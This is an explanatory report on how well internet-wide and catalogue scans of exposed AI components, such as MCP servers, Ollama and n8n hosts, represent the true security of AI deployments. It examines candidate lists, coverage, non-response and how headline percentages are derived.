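# How Well Scans of Publicly Reachable AI Components Represent the Security of AI Deployments

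## What scans of AI components measure and what they are used to claim

Security researchers and security companies scan the public internet, and public catalogues where developers share software, for components used to build AI systems, then publish how many are insecure. For example, in *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) identified 7,973 live servers that give AI applications access to outside tools and data. They found that 40.55% of these servers expose their tools without authentication, so anyone who can connect can use them without a password or key.

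The 40.55% is a share of the 7,973 servers that sent back a valid reply when a script contacted them. The script worked from a list of likely addresses supplied by Shodan and FOFA, two search engines that index devices and services on the internet. Servers that run only on somebody's laptop or sit behind a company firewall could not appear on that list, so the percentage does not cover all servers of this type, or all the ones that businesses have connected to real accounts.

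### The components and how an agent uses them

An AI agent is a system in which a language model chooses and carries out actions through software tools. The model only produces text, so another program has to turn its choice into an action, such as a database query, and return the result. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), released by Anthropic in November 2024, is an open standard for doing this. An MCP server is a program that offers tools or data to AI applications over MCP.

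The *Architecture overview* in the Model Context Protocol documentation describes how an AI application finds and uses tools. The application connects to each server that its user has set up and requests a list of tools. Each tool has a name, a plain-language description and a specification of the inputs it expects. The application merges these lists into one and shows it to the model. When the model picks a tool, the application sends the call to the right server, which runs the tool and returns the result for the model to read before its next step. A database server might offer a tool that runs queries, along with a description of the tables as background. *Exposed by Design* (Padilla, 2026) points out that the model treats tool descriptions and stored content as trusted context, so whoever controls that text can influence what the agent does.

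The model can be a self-hosted component too. Ollama is a program that runs language models on the user's own hardware, and an agent can send its prompts there instead of to a commercial provider. *Ollama in the Wild* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes how Ollama becomes reachable from the internet. It has no built-in login. A normal installation accepts connections only from the machine it runs on, but the standard setup for Docker, a common way of packaging software, accepts them from any network. Tutorials also routinely tell users to change the normal installation's setting so that their other devices can connect. Unless a firewall blocks them, strangers can then run prompts on the owner's hardware and delete the owner's models.

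Researchers also scan public catalogues. Developers post the code of MCP servers on GitHub and list the servers in registries such as Smithery and Glama, where users find and install them. Similar marketplaces carry agent skills, which are packages of instructions, sometimes with scripts, that an agent loads when a task requires them. A catalogue entry shows that a component is available to deploy, but not how many people run it, if any.

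The number of exposed AI components depends on which products are counted as AI. In October 2026 the scanning company Censys (2026) announced that exposed AI infrastructure had grown 63% in nine months. *The internet’s attack surface moves at very different speeds* (Pogorelec, 2026) gives the counts as 164,088 internet addresses in October 2025 and 267,915 in July 2026, across 44 products. The largest product is n8n, with 113,926 hosts, more than two-fifths of the total. According to *Three In Four Exposed n8n Servers Run A Release With A Critical Flaw* (Hinton, 2026), n8n began as a workflow automation tool and is now marketed for AI. It is debatable whether an n8n server used only to copy invoices into a spreadsheet is AI infrastructure. Reports also differ on the starting count. Cybersecurity Dive, reporting on a preview of the same research, gave the October 2025 figure as 183,000.

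### Where a deployment can live

A deployment here is a component that somebody has installed and set running. Many MCP deployments are local servers, which run on the user's own machine. The AI application starts a local server as a background process and exchanges messages with it directly, in what the standard calls "stdio" mode. No network is involved, so the server has no address to probe. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, an industry body, the original design of MCP had one application communicating with one local process.

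A remote server answers over HTTP, the protocol of the web, but it need not be on the public internet. A company can run one on its private network for staff only, and an AI application in the cloud can still use it. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) describes tunnels, offered as a research preview, that link Claude models to such servers with no public endpoint. In other deployments, a hosting or AI company runs the component for the customer, and what an outsider sees depends on that provider. Some providers keep the component behind their own login, while Padilla notes that several popular hosting platforms give each server a public hostname and leave access control to the developer.

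The rest are on the public internet, many of them for good reason. For example, the software company Sentry runs an official MCP server on its own platform so that many customers can connect to it. We therefore call a server *reachable* if it answers a probe from the public internet, and *open* if it lets a caller without credentials list its tools or use them.

The difference between those two senses of "open" matters, and so does the kind of login a researcher looks for. Padilla reports that 91.8% of 414 audited servers lacked OAuth, the standard method by which a user grants one application limited access to an account on another. That figure is not directly comparable with the 40.55%, because a server without OAuth may still require a fixed key, as 2,312 of the 7,973 servers found by Zhou and colleagues did. About 70% of the servers in their data lacked OAuth. In one of Padilla's own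 scanning runs, 106 of 464 servers (23%) let callers use tools with no credentials at all.

### Two ways of scanning

A network scan sends probes to internet addresses or hostnames and records any responses. Researchers first need a list of addresses to try. Xu and colleagues, looking for Ollama, tried every public address in IPv4, the older and still dominant address system, every day for a year. That works when a program normally listens on a known port. MCP servers have no fixed port, so Zhou and colleagues began with search engines, and Padilla combined eleven sources, including code hosts and the public logs of web certificates.

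The scanner then confirms each candidate by sending a request that only the right kind of software will answer properly, and discards any that fail. All the MCP network scans mentioned so far relied on the standard's opening handshake, in which client and server exchange version numbers. The version of the standard released on 28 July 2026 drops that handshake and makes every request self-contained (Model Context Protocol, 2026), so scanners will need another way to recognise servers that support only the new version. Results may also depend on the network the probes are sent from, because a server may treat one network differently from another.

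Then the researchers test for the property they care about, which can be as simple as reading a version number or requesting the tool list without credentials. For *MCP Servers on the Internet*, Censys, which sells scan data, counted 12,520 MCP services in April 2026 and listed what they offered, but did not run any tools. A tool with an alarming name may do nothing when called. Padilla's software went further and sent test inputs to live tools. Finally, researchers calculate the share of confirmed components that have the property. Zhou and colleagues confirmed 7,973 of 28,715 candidates as live MCP servers, found 3,233 of those without authentication, and published 3,233 divided by 7,973.

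A catalogue scan analyses the entries or code in a public registry, marketplace or code host without contacting any running system. Zha, Li and colleagues (2026) describe one in unusual detail in *Agent Smith in Action*. The paper's subtitle includes the words "Internet-scale", but they worked only on copies of public code. Between April and July 2025 they gathered 17,972 records from GitHub and four marketplaces. They removed 3,699 that were dead links or projects with no verifiable way to start an MCP server, 3,450 that offered no tools, and 702 duplicates. They then ran the code of the remaining 10,121 servers through an automated analyser.

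The analyser produced 27,123 reports of possible flaws, and 31.05% of these involved a chain of several tools. That percentage is a share of reports, not of servers, and Zha and colleagues state that it does not measure how common confirmed vulnerabilities are. To check the analyser, they drew 100 servers from the corpus, tried to reproduce all 150 reports on them in an isolated environment, and succeeded with 124.

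Catalogue scans differ greatly in size because researchers choose which candidates to collect. Anthropic's own directory has a little over 950 MCP servers, *What Happens Locally, Leaks Globally* (2026) drew 10,655 from GitHub and a group of registries, and Schipper's *MCP server security scores are review prompts, not verdicts* (2026) covers 74,101. Wording also makes the counts harder to compare. The headline of The Hacker News' *Welcome to the Jungle* (2026), on findings by the security company OX, refers to 15,465 "public MCP servers". These are indexed entries, some with expired domains, whereas the 7,973 servers of Zhou and colleagues all answered over the internet.

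Two catalogue scans can also produce different results because they use different tests. Schipper's scanner puts 63% of servers in its lowest risk band. *Rethinking MCP Security*, a July 2026 study that Schipper discusses, found that existing scanners marked 96.89% of servers as risky, and concluded that those signals were unreliable.

### One scan, several percentages

Suppose that 1,000 deployments of a component exist and a researcher wants to know how many have a certain flaw. These 1,000 are the target population, the full set of deployments that a claim is about. Only 100 are reachable. The candidate list omits 20 of those, so the scan finds 80. The researcher manages to test 50 of the 80, and 20 of those tested have the flaw.

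| Flawed deployments divided by | Result | Population described |
|---|---|---|
| 50 tested | 40% | deployments that the researcher could test |
| 80 found | 25% | deployments that the scan found |
| 100 reachable | 20% | deployments on the public internet |
| 1,000 in total | 2% | all deployments |

The arithmetic in every row is correct. Prevalence is the share of a stated population that has a given property, and the scan measured it only for the 50 tested deployments, where it was 40%. The lower percentages assume that every untested deployment is sound, which nobody has checked.

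Coverage is the share of the target population that the scan finds. Here it is 8%, or 80% if the researcher set out to describe only reachable deployments. Non-response is the failure to get an answer or a test result from something on the candidate list, and it affects 30 of the 80. If strict logins blocked the researcher from testing those 30, the 40% probably overstates the problem among the 80, but it may not if the 30 crashed.

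A scan also misses deployments that shut down before it runs. Suppose that another 300 deployments, most of them quick experiments with no login, had started up and shut down in the month before the scan. The table would include none of them. A researcher who used the 40% to describe everything that ran that month would commit survivorship bias, the error that comes from observing only what lasted long enough to be observed.

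According to Hinton's headline, three in four exposed n8n servers run a release with a critical flaw. Censys could read the version number on 89% of those servers, and 76% of the servers it could read ran an affected release, which is about 68% of all exposed n8n servers. That fits the count of roughly 77,000 out of nearly 114,000 in Sabin (2026), *Companies are building with AI — and exposing new security risks*. "Three in four" holds for all exposed servers only if those whose version Censys could not read run affected releases at the same rate as the rest.

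### Five kinds of claim

People use scans to support claims of different strength, often in the same article. The most modest claim is that a given flaw exists outside the laboratory, and one confirmed case is enough to show this. For example, Zhou and colleagues found an internal customer-records server that let any caller query more than 5,000 entries, including names, phone numbers and addresses.

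A count is a stronger claim, that at least N servers have the flaw, with N being 20 in the invented case. Sabin's 77,000 is also a count, but of servers running an affected version, and Sabin adds that the findings do not establish whether those servers can be attacked in practice.

The next kind of claim is a percentage of reachable servers. Most readers will take "40.55% of live remote MCP servers" as a statement about the whole public internet.

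The fourth claim extends the percentage to all deployments, including those on laptops and private networks that no outside probe can contact. Nobody has a reliable total for these. MCP's maintainers report close to half a billion downloads a month of the main software kits for building with the protocol, but that figure doesn't count running servers. Writers seldom state the claim as a percentage and tend to make it with words like "ecosystem". Padilla, whose study leaves out local servers by design, concludes that the MCP server ecosystem operates "below the minimum operational security baseline of conventional internet services".

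Last is a claim about expected harm, which is what an insurer or a regulator usually wants to know. For each deployment, take the probability that somebody abuses the flaw over some period, multiply it by the loss that would follow, and add up the results:

expected harm = p₁ × L₁ + p₂ × L₂ + … + pₙ × Lₙ

A scan helps estimate the number of terms in this sum and perhaps some of the probabilities, but it gives much less information about the losses. Hinton, writing for the insurance trade, stresses that underwriters can see exposed n8n servers from outside, but also repeats the caution in Censys's report that exposure alone does not prove a system is vulnerable or compromised. In its study of MCP servers, Censys acknowledges that many may be personal projects or experiments, and worries more about the single server that someone inside a large organisation put online without understanding the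 risk. On that view, one term could outweigh thousands of others, and a percentage would not show this.

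## How the list of candidates is built and what it leaves out

A scan can count a deployment only if it is on the researchers' candidate list, which is the set of addresses, hostnames or catalogue entries they decide to try. Different lists give very different totals. In September 2025, Cisco's *Detecting Exposed LLM Servers* reported 1,139 Ollama servers open to the internet, while Censys' *Ollama Drama*, written the same month, reported Ollama on 21,100 hosts. Cisco had searched an index compiled by another company, whereas Censys had scanned the internet itself.

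### Sweeping addresses and ports

The most direct way to build a list is to try every address. IPv4 has about 4.3 billion addresses, and a free tool called ZMap can probe one port on all of them in under an hour. A port is a number that a computer uses to decide which program should receive a connection. Each address has 65,535 ports, so a sweep of every port on every address would take about 280 trillion probes.

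Researchers therefore pick the ports where they expect to find the software. Most Ollama installations keep the default port, but more than a quarter of the instances Censys found were on other ports, some of them apparently random. Censys suspects that the owners were trying to hide them. A scan of only the default port misses these instances, and their owners may well think more about security than the average owner.

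Web services are spread across many more ports. *Censys* (Durumeric, Clark and colleagues, 2025), an account of the company's scanning by its own staff, cites research showing that under 3% of HTTP services use port 80, the standard port for HTTP. MCP servers communicate over HTTP and have no standard port of their own, so scanning a short list of ports will miss most of them.

Censys scans some ports and networks more often than others. Every day it probes all IPv4 addresses on roughly 200 ports that are busy or important. It probes the networks of known cloud providers on 300 ports at least once a day, because cloud services come and go quickly. A slower sweep covers every port and takes nine months. If a developer puts a server on an unusual port for one week, the slow sweep has about a one in forty chance of finding it.

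Censys fills some of this gap by using several dozen statistical models to find patterns in the services it already knows about and predict where to probe next. For example, if most machines at one hosting company that run a certain database also run a control panel on an unusual port, Censys might try that port on the company's other database machines.

Prediction finds many services that a sweep would miss, but the result is not a random sample, because the models can only suggest places that resemble ones already in the data. They will easily find a server that a thousand people set up from the same template, and will probably miss one that an engineer configured by hand on an arbitrary port. If the two groups require logins at different rates, the scan's percentage will be wrong, and finding more servers the same way won't correct it. Durumeric and colleagues acknowledge the bias and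 say they cannot concretely explain why certain services appear in their data. They also report that the services found in 2021 by GPS, an academic prediction system, overlapped little with Censys's.

One suggested way to get a representative sample is a subsampled scan, which probes only a random selection of address and port combinations. Every service at an IPv4 address then has the same chance of selection, so the share of flawed servers in the sample is a fair estimate of the share among all servers that would respond. But MCP servers are rare. A random 0.1% of the address and port space would contain at most about 21 of the 21,000 MCP servers that Censys had on record in May 2026. If 40% of those 21 lacked a login, the true share could easily be anywhere from 20% to 60%.

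### How much of the internet Censys finds

Durumeric and colleagues tested Censys's coverage with a subsampled scan. For a week from 20 August 2024, they probed a random 0.1% of all IPv4 address and port combinations and found 4.1 million services. They discarded the 0.2% of hosts that gave nearly identical replies on more than 20 ports, because such hosts seem to offer a service on every port, and in this type of scan these apparent services outnumber the genuine ones. They then checked how many of the remaining services were already in Censys's data. They estimate that Censys finds 98% of services on the ten most common ports, 97% on the 100 most common and 62% across all ports.

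The 62% figure is the relevant one for software on unusual ports. Censys lists 794 million IPv4 services, and its staff estimate that 92% of the listings are accurate, or about 730 million. If that is 62% of the total, Censys misses roughly 450 million live services.

Censys has a commercial interest in a high figure, but its staff published the method and the least flattering number along with the others. The test's limited scope is a bigger concern. Machines that ignore scanners are missing from both sides of the comparison, and the test looked only at services that answer at an IPv4 address. It also ran three months before Anthropic released MCP, so it gives no coverage figure for MCP servers. The average is not a substitute, because the staff point out that industrial control systems are so rare that finding many more of them would barely change overall coverage.

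A second test compared Censys with four rival search engines. The researchers picked 10,000 random addresses, looked each one up in every engine, and pooled the reported services that they confirmed were still live. The table gives the share of this pool reported by Censys and by each of the two engines that Zhou and colleagues used to find MCP servers.

| Ports | Censys | Shodan | FOFA |
|---|---|---|---|
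| Ten most common | 96% | 80% | 63% |
| Rest of the 100 most common | 92% | 40% | 62% |
| All others | 82% | 10% | 43% |

Censys's 82% in the last row is well above the 62% it scored across all ports in the first test, mainly because the denominator is smaller. The pool contains only services that at least one engine had found, so a service that all five missed does not lower any engine's score. In a blog post about the evaluation, Censys says that it covers 82% of IPv4 services across all ports, but the 62% is a better estimate of its share of all live services.

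The engines also differ in speed. In September 2024 the researchers set up 100 decoy machines on Google's cloud and found that Censys took 12.3 hours on average to connect to them, while Shodan took 76.5. A candidate list from Shodan will therefore omit many servers that stay up for only a day or two. Given more time, the engines do reach services on unusual ports. *Revealing the black box of device search engine* (2025), which used 28 decoys over a year, concluded that moving a service to another port hardly helps its owner avoid being scanned.

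### Servers that answer only to a hostname

One address can serve hundreds of websites. The visitor's browser sends a hostname, and the server at that address uses it to select the right site. A scanner that has only the address gets an error or a default page. According to Durumeric and colleagues, most web services are reachable only by hostname.

When Censys counted 12,520 MCP services in April 2026, 7,697 of them (61.5%) responded at the bare IP address and 4,823 (38.5%) required a hostname. A scan of addresses alone would have missed the second group. Its true share is probably higher than 38.5%, since a scanner can find these servers only if it already knows their names. Censys's ranking of countries, which puts the United States first with 3,057 services, also leaves out the 4,823 that require a hostname.

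Scanners collect hostnames from several sources. The richest is probably certificate transparency logs, which are public records of the certificates that websites use for encrypted connections. When a recognised authority issues a certificate for a new hostname, the name normally appears in a log within hours. The logs leave out servers that have no encryption or use a certificate their owner made. They also leave out individual hostnames under a wildcard certificate, which covers every hostname under one domain and which hosting platforms commonly use for their customers. Censys adds names from web redirects and from commercial records of hostname lookups.

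An MCP server often sits at a sub-page of a site, so a scanner that knows the hostname may still miss it. Censys fetches the front page and then requests further pages according to the software it recognises there. If the front page is blank or belongs to an unrelated product, Censys may never send the request that would reveal the MCP server. It also revisits hostnames less often than IP addresses, at least monthly compared with at least daily.

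IPv6, the newer address system, has too many addresses for scanners to try them all. A single standard IPv6 subnet, such as a home or small office might have, contains about 18 quintillion addresses. Censys sends 26.5 million probes a second, so it would need about 22,000 years to try one port on every address in the subnet. Scanners instead use lists of addresses found in other sources. In *Scanning the IPv6 Internet*, Gasser, Scheitle and colleagues (2016) built an early list from traffic records, hostname data and route tracing, collecting 150 million addresses in four weeks from 84% of the networks that make up the internet. Many soon stopped responding, partly because devices change their IPv6 addresses to protect privacy, and the researchers recommended concentrating on addresses that stay stable for at least a week.

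Censys probes IPv6 addresses that it learns from hostnames, but Durumeric and colleagues did not evaluate how many it finds. They argue that the missed services matter little to their customers, since most IPv6 services are also available over IPv4 and attackers would struggle to find the rest. That is a reasonable argument about risk, but it does not help a researcher estimate how many servers exist.

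### The Ollama count that grew 22-fold

Most studies of AI components take their candidates from a search engine's index instead of running their own scan. This is quick, and Cisco also preferred it on ethical grounds because it finds servers without probing strangers' systems in bulk. But the list can contain only what the engine has found, correctly identified and kept in its index.

Scans can badly misidentify software. In August 2024, Shodan listed 216,000 systems as running CODESYS, software for industrial controllers, but Durumeric and colleagues could confirm only about 2,600. Shodan's rule was to look for two common words on one port, and many ordinary web servers matched it. A rule that is too narrow instead misses real servers.

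Cisco's researchers used a fairly narrow rule to find Ollama servers, taking hosts from Shodan that were on Ollama's default port and mentioned the product by name. They acknowledge that this misses hosts that Shodan has not indexed, hosts behind a proxy that strips the identifying text, and hosts on other ports. They also report that their tool found over 1,000 of the 1,139 servers within ten minutes, and present this as a sign of how widespread the problem is. But the tool was reading records from a database, so its speed is weak evidence of how common exposed servers are.

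Seven months later, insecurestack's *EU's exposed AI infrastructure* reported over 25,000 Ollama hosts on Shodan, 22 times Cisco's figure. The author acknowledges that Shodan has become better at recognising Ollama but doubts that this explains such a large increase. The post's method note shows that it searched by Shodan's own product label, whereas Cisco matched a port and a keyword, although the post describes the two searches as the same.

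Censys's count from September 2025 is the best check on the apparent 22-fold rise. Censys had already found Ollama on 21,100 hosts in the month when Cisco published 1,139. If Shodan had seen as many, the rise to 25,000 would have been about 18%. Censys suspected that about half of its hosts were decoys, fake services that researchers run to attract attackers, and cut its figure to 10,600. If the 25,000 on Shodan included no decoys, the number of real servers could have grown 2.4-fold, but a list of that size very likely includes many. Exposure probably did increase over those months, but by far less than 22-fold.

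By May 2026, Shodan and Censys seem to have converged on similar counts of exposed Ollama deployments. longform.social compared them on 11 May and put the number at about 25,000 to 30,000. SentinelOne's *Silent Brothers*, a joint study with Censys, reports roughly 175,000, but it counts every host seen over many months, so it doesn't contradict the lower figure.

Even one company's figures may not be comparable over time. Cybersecurity Dive, reporting on the preview of Censys's 2026 report, gave more than 294,000 addresses with exposed AI infrastructure for early 2026. The final report gives 267,915 for July, about 9% fewer, although both versions report growth. Between the two versions, Censys may have changed which products it counts or how it recognises them.

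### Why counts of MCP servers differ

Counts of MCP servers range from under 500 to over 21,000. Some of the difference is growth, since MCP is new. But the researchers also used different lists and counted different things.

The earliest counts date from mid-2025. Goldberg's *Exposing the Unseen* describes how the security company Knostic used more than 100 Shodan search filters to find 1,862 servers. TrendAI's *Update on Exposed MCP Servers* reports 492 servers for July 2025 and 1,467 a few months later. TrendAI counted only confirmed servers with neither a client login nor encrypted traffic, so low totals are to be expected. The most recent figure is in Aleinikov's *MCP Server Security Best Practices & OAuth Guide (2026 Data)* (2026), which reports in December that 53% of 8,774 remote servers have no authentication.

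| Source | Date | Candidate list | Count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goldberg | July 2025 | Shodan | 1,862 servers |
| Zhou and colleagues | published May 2026 | Shodan and FOFA | 7,973 combinations of address and port |
| Censys | 28 April 2026 | its own scans, on day four of a new probe | 12,520 services |
| Censys | 6 May 2026 | the same, eight days later | over 21,000 servers |
| Padilla | July 2026 | eleven sources | 640 distinct web addresses |
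| Aleinikov | December 2026 | data from AllMCPs | 8,774 remote servers |

The two Censys rows show how much a scan's own progress can raise its count. Censys began to probe for MCP on 24 April 2026. Between 28 April and 6 May its total rose by more than two-thirds. It is hard to believe that developers put over 8,000 new servers online in those eight days, so most of the rise must have come from the probe working through addresses and hostnames that Censys already knew. Censys warned in its report that the numbers would change quickly, both because its scanners would find more servers and because adoption was growing. If Censys revisits hostnames on its usual monthly schedule, the total for 6 May was still incomplete.

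Zhou and colleagues removed duplicates by address and port, so they counted servers that share both and differ only in hostname as one. Censys found its 12,520 services on just 8,758 addresses, one of which hosted 177 services. Counted by address, the two studies' totals are much closer than 7,973 and 12,520. The studies' dates may also be further apart than they look. The security flaw that Zhou and colleagues reported in an exposed customer-records server has an official identifier from 2025, so they must have done at least some of their scanning well before they published.

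Shodan and FOFA would also be expected to report lower totals because general-purpose scanners send ordinary web requests, which an MCP server may answer with a plain error. Unless that reply includes a telltale header or phrase, nothing in the index identifies the machine as an MCP server. Censys's new probe instead used the protocol itself.

Padilla used the most sources but found the fewest servers. The eleven sources were certificate logs, the search engines Censys, FOFA and Shodan, the code hosts GitHub and Hugging Face, the package registries npm and PyPI, and the MCP directories Smithery, Glama and PulseMCP. Padilla is surely right that no single source captures the population adequately. But the software collected at most 500 results per query from Censys, whose index held over 21,000 MCP servers. Many candidates from the package registries were project homepages, which may not be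 MCP servers. Padilla also confirmed a server only if it completed the opening handshake, which excludes any server that requires a login first. Padilla's largest run had 4,110 candidates, compared with 28,715 for Zhou and colleagues.

Padilla's separate runs show that the number of confirmed servers can change out of proportion to the length of the candidate list. Between 18 and 21 July, the list grew from 3,485 candidates to 3,948, while the number of confirmed servers rose from 140 to 464. By 24 July, the list had grown to 4,110, but the number of confirmed servers had fallen to 296. Padilla attributes the fall to servers disappearing. The earlier rise looks more like an improvement in the scanner than a threefold increase in servers over three days.

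Padilla correctly calls the 640 a lower bound on the number of servers. The percentages from the same data could be too high or too low, because nobody knows whether the missing servers are better or worse protected. Directories and code hosts over-represent projects whose authors want strangers to find them, so a company's internal server, exposed by mistake, is unlikely to have a directory entry.

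Goldberg's study clearly shows how a candidate list can shape a finding. Knostic's researchers checked 119 of the 1,862 servers by hand, and all 119 listed their tools without authentication, compared with 40.55% of servers in Zhou and colleagues' data. Goldberg explains that the team mapped servers that responded to handshakes from callers without credentials. Servers that rejected such callers had little chance of getting on the list, so the result is partly due to the selection and is weak evidence that nearly all MCP servers were open in 2025.

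The rise from 40.55% to Aleinikov's 53% is likewise not evidence that security is getting worse, because the second figure comes from a different list, which Aleinikov describes as "AllMCPs 33k+ telemetry". Aleinikov's December total of 8,774 also doesn't mean that the number of servers has fallen by more than half since May.

### Catalogues as candidate lists

A catalogue scan uses a registry or code host as its list of candidates. Padilla reviews three such studies, all about MCP. Li and Gao's study covers 67,057 registry entries, VIPER-MCP covers 39,884 GitHub repositories, and Hasan and colleagues' study covers 1,899 open-source repositories. The largest list is 35 times the size of the smallest.

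An entry can correspond to no deployments or to thousands, and some entries do not work. Schipper describes MCPZoo, a collection of 64,611 distinct servers. Researchers got somewhat more than 37,288 of them, about 58%, running well enough to test. The rest may need a particular account or configuration, or they may be abandoned. Among the entries that run, a catalogue scan gives a project with one user the same weight as a project with a million. Suppose that 90 of 100 entries have a flaw, but the ten without it account for 95% of installations. The scan would find the flaw in 90% of entries, but only 5% of deployments would have it.

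The deployed version may also differ from the published one because, according to Padilla, operators run old versions, wrap the server in other software, and apply their own settings. A catalogue scan cannot detect whether an operator has put a company login page in front of a server whose code has none, or has switched off a login that the code supports.

The official MCP Registry opened as a preview in September 2025. Its documentation describes it as a "centralized metadata repository for publicly accessible MCP servers". It holds server descriptions that developers submit themselves. When the registry opened, Model Context Protocol (2025) said users could report spam, malicious code and impersonation, and maintainers would then remove the offending entries. An entry can therefore be public for some time before anyone checks it. According to gentic.news, the registry listed 9,652 servers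 on 24 May 2026, the most recent count available. Commercial marketplaces may be no stricter. The Hacker News reported that the security company OX found no vetting by marketplaces across the 15,465 servers it studied. Some entries pointed to machines behind consumer tunnelling services, which can give a home computer a public address.

Unofficial directories are larger. Nordic APIs' *10 Interesting MCP Statistics* reports over 21,000 servers on MCP.so and over 23,000 on Glama. The MCP.so figure matches Censys's total for May 2026 only by coincidence, because MCP.so lists software that people can install or connect to, while Censys counted running services that answered a probe.

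A catalogue does include local servers, a large group that no network scan can reach. PulseMCP, one of the directories, estimates that there were 67 million downloads of local servers in April 2026. Many of those downloads will be automatic or repeated, so the figure is not a count of running copies. But if researchers confirm a flaw in the code of a popular local server, it affects everyone who runs that version with the vulnerable feature switched on.

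## Hosts that do not answer the scanner

Even with a perfect candidate list, a scan would miss some live servers because they don't answer its probes. The best evidence on how many comes from Wan, Izhikevich and colleagues (2020), who scanned the whole IPv4 internet from seven networks at once for *On the Origin of Scanning*. They concluded that such losses rarely change the results of a global survey. But they studied ordinary web and remote-login servers, which number in the tens of millions, while scans of AI components cover far smaller groups.

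### What silence can mean

A scanner first sends a machine a short packet to request a connection on one port. If a program is listening there, the machine accepts. If not, the machine may send back a refusal. Often the scanner receives no reply, for any of the reasons in this table.

| Reason for the silence | Would a later probe get through? | Would a probe from another network? |
|---|---|---|
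| The packet or the reply got lost | Usually | Usually |
| The route between the two networks failed briefly | Yes, once it recovers | Usually |
| The machine limits new connections | Sometimes | Sometimes |
| The owner or hosting company blocks the scanner's address | No | Yes |
| The network admits only certain countries | No | Yes, from a permitted country |
| A firewall admits only addresses on an approved list | No | No |
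| A router shares one public address among several devices (address translation) and does not pass the probe on | No | No |
| There is no machine at the address | No | No |

The researcher's records look the same in all eight cases. Fast scanners such as ZMap send probes without keeping track of each one, so they cannot tell a lost packet from an empty address. Checking every address that did not answer would also take far too long. Wan and colleagues found about 58 million HTTP servers on some 3.6 billion public addresses, so more than 98% of the addresses had no server they could detect.

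Whether a machine replies also depends on the type of probe. ZMap originally sent the smallest packets the standard allows. *Ten Years of ZMap* (Durumeric, Adrian and colleagues, 2024) reports that adding any one of four common optional fields raised the number of responding web hosts by 1.5–2.0%. Using different kinds of probe makes a much larger difference. *Towards Improving Outage Detection with Multiple Probing Protocols* (Sethuraman, Bischof and Dainotti) combines surveys that use ping, the simplest test of whether a machine is online, with Censys's scans from the same period. The pings found 660 million hosts in an average survey, and the Censys data raised the total to 820 million. About a fifth of the hosts had therefore not answered a ping, although some may have changed address between the two scans.

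### Scanning from seven networks at once

A probe's vantage point is the network it comes from. Wan and colleagues ran three trials, in October, November and December 2019. They scanned from universities and research institutes in Australia, Brazil, Germany, Japan and the United States, from Censys and, in one trial, from the cloud provider Carinet. Stanford University ran two scans in parallel, one from a single address and one from 64. In each trial, every vantage point probed the same addresses at about the same time, looking for HTTP, HTTPS (encrypted web) and SSH (remote login) servers. The scanner sent each address two probes in quick succession and, if a machine accepted the connection, followed up with a request in the relevant protocol.

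Nobody has a list of all live hosts to check such a scan against, so the researchers defined "ground truth" as every host that completed the exchange with at least one vantage point in that trial. This gave about 58 million HTTP, 41 million HTTPS and 20 million SSH hosts. The table shows the average share of these that each vantage point missed, leaving out Carinet.

| Vantage point | HTTP | HTTPS | SSH |
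|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | 3.3% | 2.7% | 16.2% |
| Brazil | 3.0% | 1.8% | 12.0% |
| Germany | 3.3% | 3.2% | 11.6% |
| Japan | 2.7% | 2.1% | 15.7% |
| United States, 1 address | 2.5% | 1.7% | 15.3% |
| United States, 64 addresses | 2.0% | 1.3% | 9.5% |
| Censys | 7.5% | 4.2% | 14.7% |

The paper's abstract gives slightly different ranges: 1.6–8.4% for HTTP, 1.5–4.6% for HTTPS and 8.3–18.2% for SSH. Either way, scans lose more hosts than researchers had believed. ZMap's designers had estimated that one probe per address would find 97.9% of hosts, assuming that packets are lost at random. Wan and colleagues put the figure at 96.3%, so a typical scan misses nearly twice as many hosts as the designers thought.

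### Temporary and lasting losses

Just over half of the missed hosts (51.6%) were missing only temporarily, meaning the vantage point failed to reach them in one trial but reached them in another. A third were missing in all three trials. The rest appeared in only one trial, and the researchers could not tell whether they had gone offline.

Random packet loss explains only part of why scans temporarily miss hosts. Between 14% and 36% of these losses coincided with short outages, most of which affected a single vantage point. One hour of one trial accounted for 8% of all the hosts the Brazilian scan temporarily missed, and those hosts were spread over 39% of the networks scanned, including Amazon's. OpenSSH, a widely used SSH program, randomly refuses new connections when too many clients are waiting to log in, which accounted for 32–63% of the missed SSH hosts.

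Blocking was the main reason Censys persistently missed hosts. Censys scans far more than the universities do, and in every trial it failed to reach the same 2.9 million HTTP hosts, 5% of the total. Three hosting companies accounted for 67% of these hosts but under 4% of all HTTP hosts. Blocking by one of them, DXTL Tseung Kwan O Service, was the main reason Censys could not reach 27% of HTTP hosts in South Africa and 43% in Bangladesh. Censys has since changed its scanning addresses. A repeat of the HTTP scan in September 2020 from a new Censys address missed 2.4% of hosts.

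Some networks block traffic from whole countries. More than 100 American networks, mostly those of small financial, healthcare and utility companies, did not answer the Brazilian scan at all. The Brazilian address had never been used for scanning, so its history cannot have been the reason. The researchers suggest that American companies block Brazil because the Mirai malware had infected many devices there. About 1% of Japanese and 2% of Australian HTTP hosts answered only probes from their own country.

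A network can detect a scan by counting how many of its addresses each source contacts. *A Multi-Cloud View of Internet Background Radiation* (2026) uses a rule from the security tool Zeek, which flags any source that contacts 25 or more addresses on one port within five minutes. Each of Wan and colleagues' scans took about 21 hours. At that speed, a scan from one address would contact about 260 machines every five minutes on a university network with 65,536 addresses, ten times the limit. If the scan were split among 64 sources, each would contact about four. This probably helps to explain why Stanford's 64-address scan missed the fewest hosts. Ruhr University Bochum, for example, answered all the vantage points for the first two hours of the first HTTPS scan, then answered only the one with 64 addresses. The university's network administrators confirmed this behaviour.

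Owners can instead ask scanning companies to leave them out, but few do. Durumeric and colleagues report that Censys has excluded 39 organisations, which together hold 0.03% of all addresses. Asking may also not work. *Please Stop Knocking on My Door* (Kasama, Endo and colleagues, 2025) identified 46 organisations that scan the internet. Nearly 70% of the scanners that seemed to be doing surveys did not reveal who they were, and about half of those that could be identified had no effective way to opt out. Blocking scanners is easier. SANS, a security training organisation, publishes the addresses of research scanners, which network owners can use to block them. SANS sees little value in blocking them, although some of its own decoys do so. The well-known scanners, on which most studies of AI components depend, are the easiest to block this way.

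### What retries and extra vantage points recover

Wan and colleagues tested how much of the loss a researcher can recover. The table gives the median share of HTTP hosts found.

| Vantage points | One probe per address | Two probes in quick succession |
|---|---|---|
| One | 95.5% | 96.9% |
| Two | 98.3% | 98.9% |
| Three | 99.1% | 99.4% |

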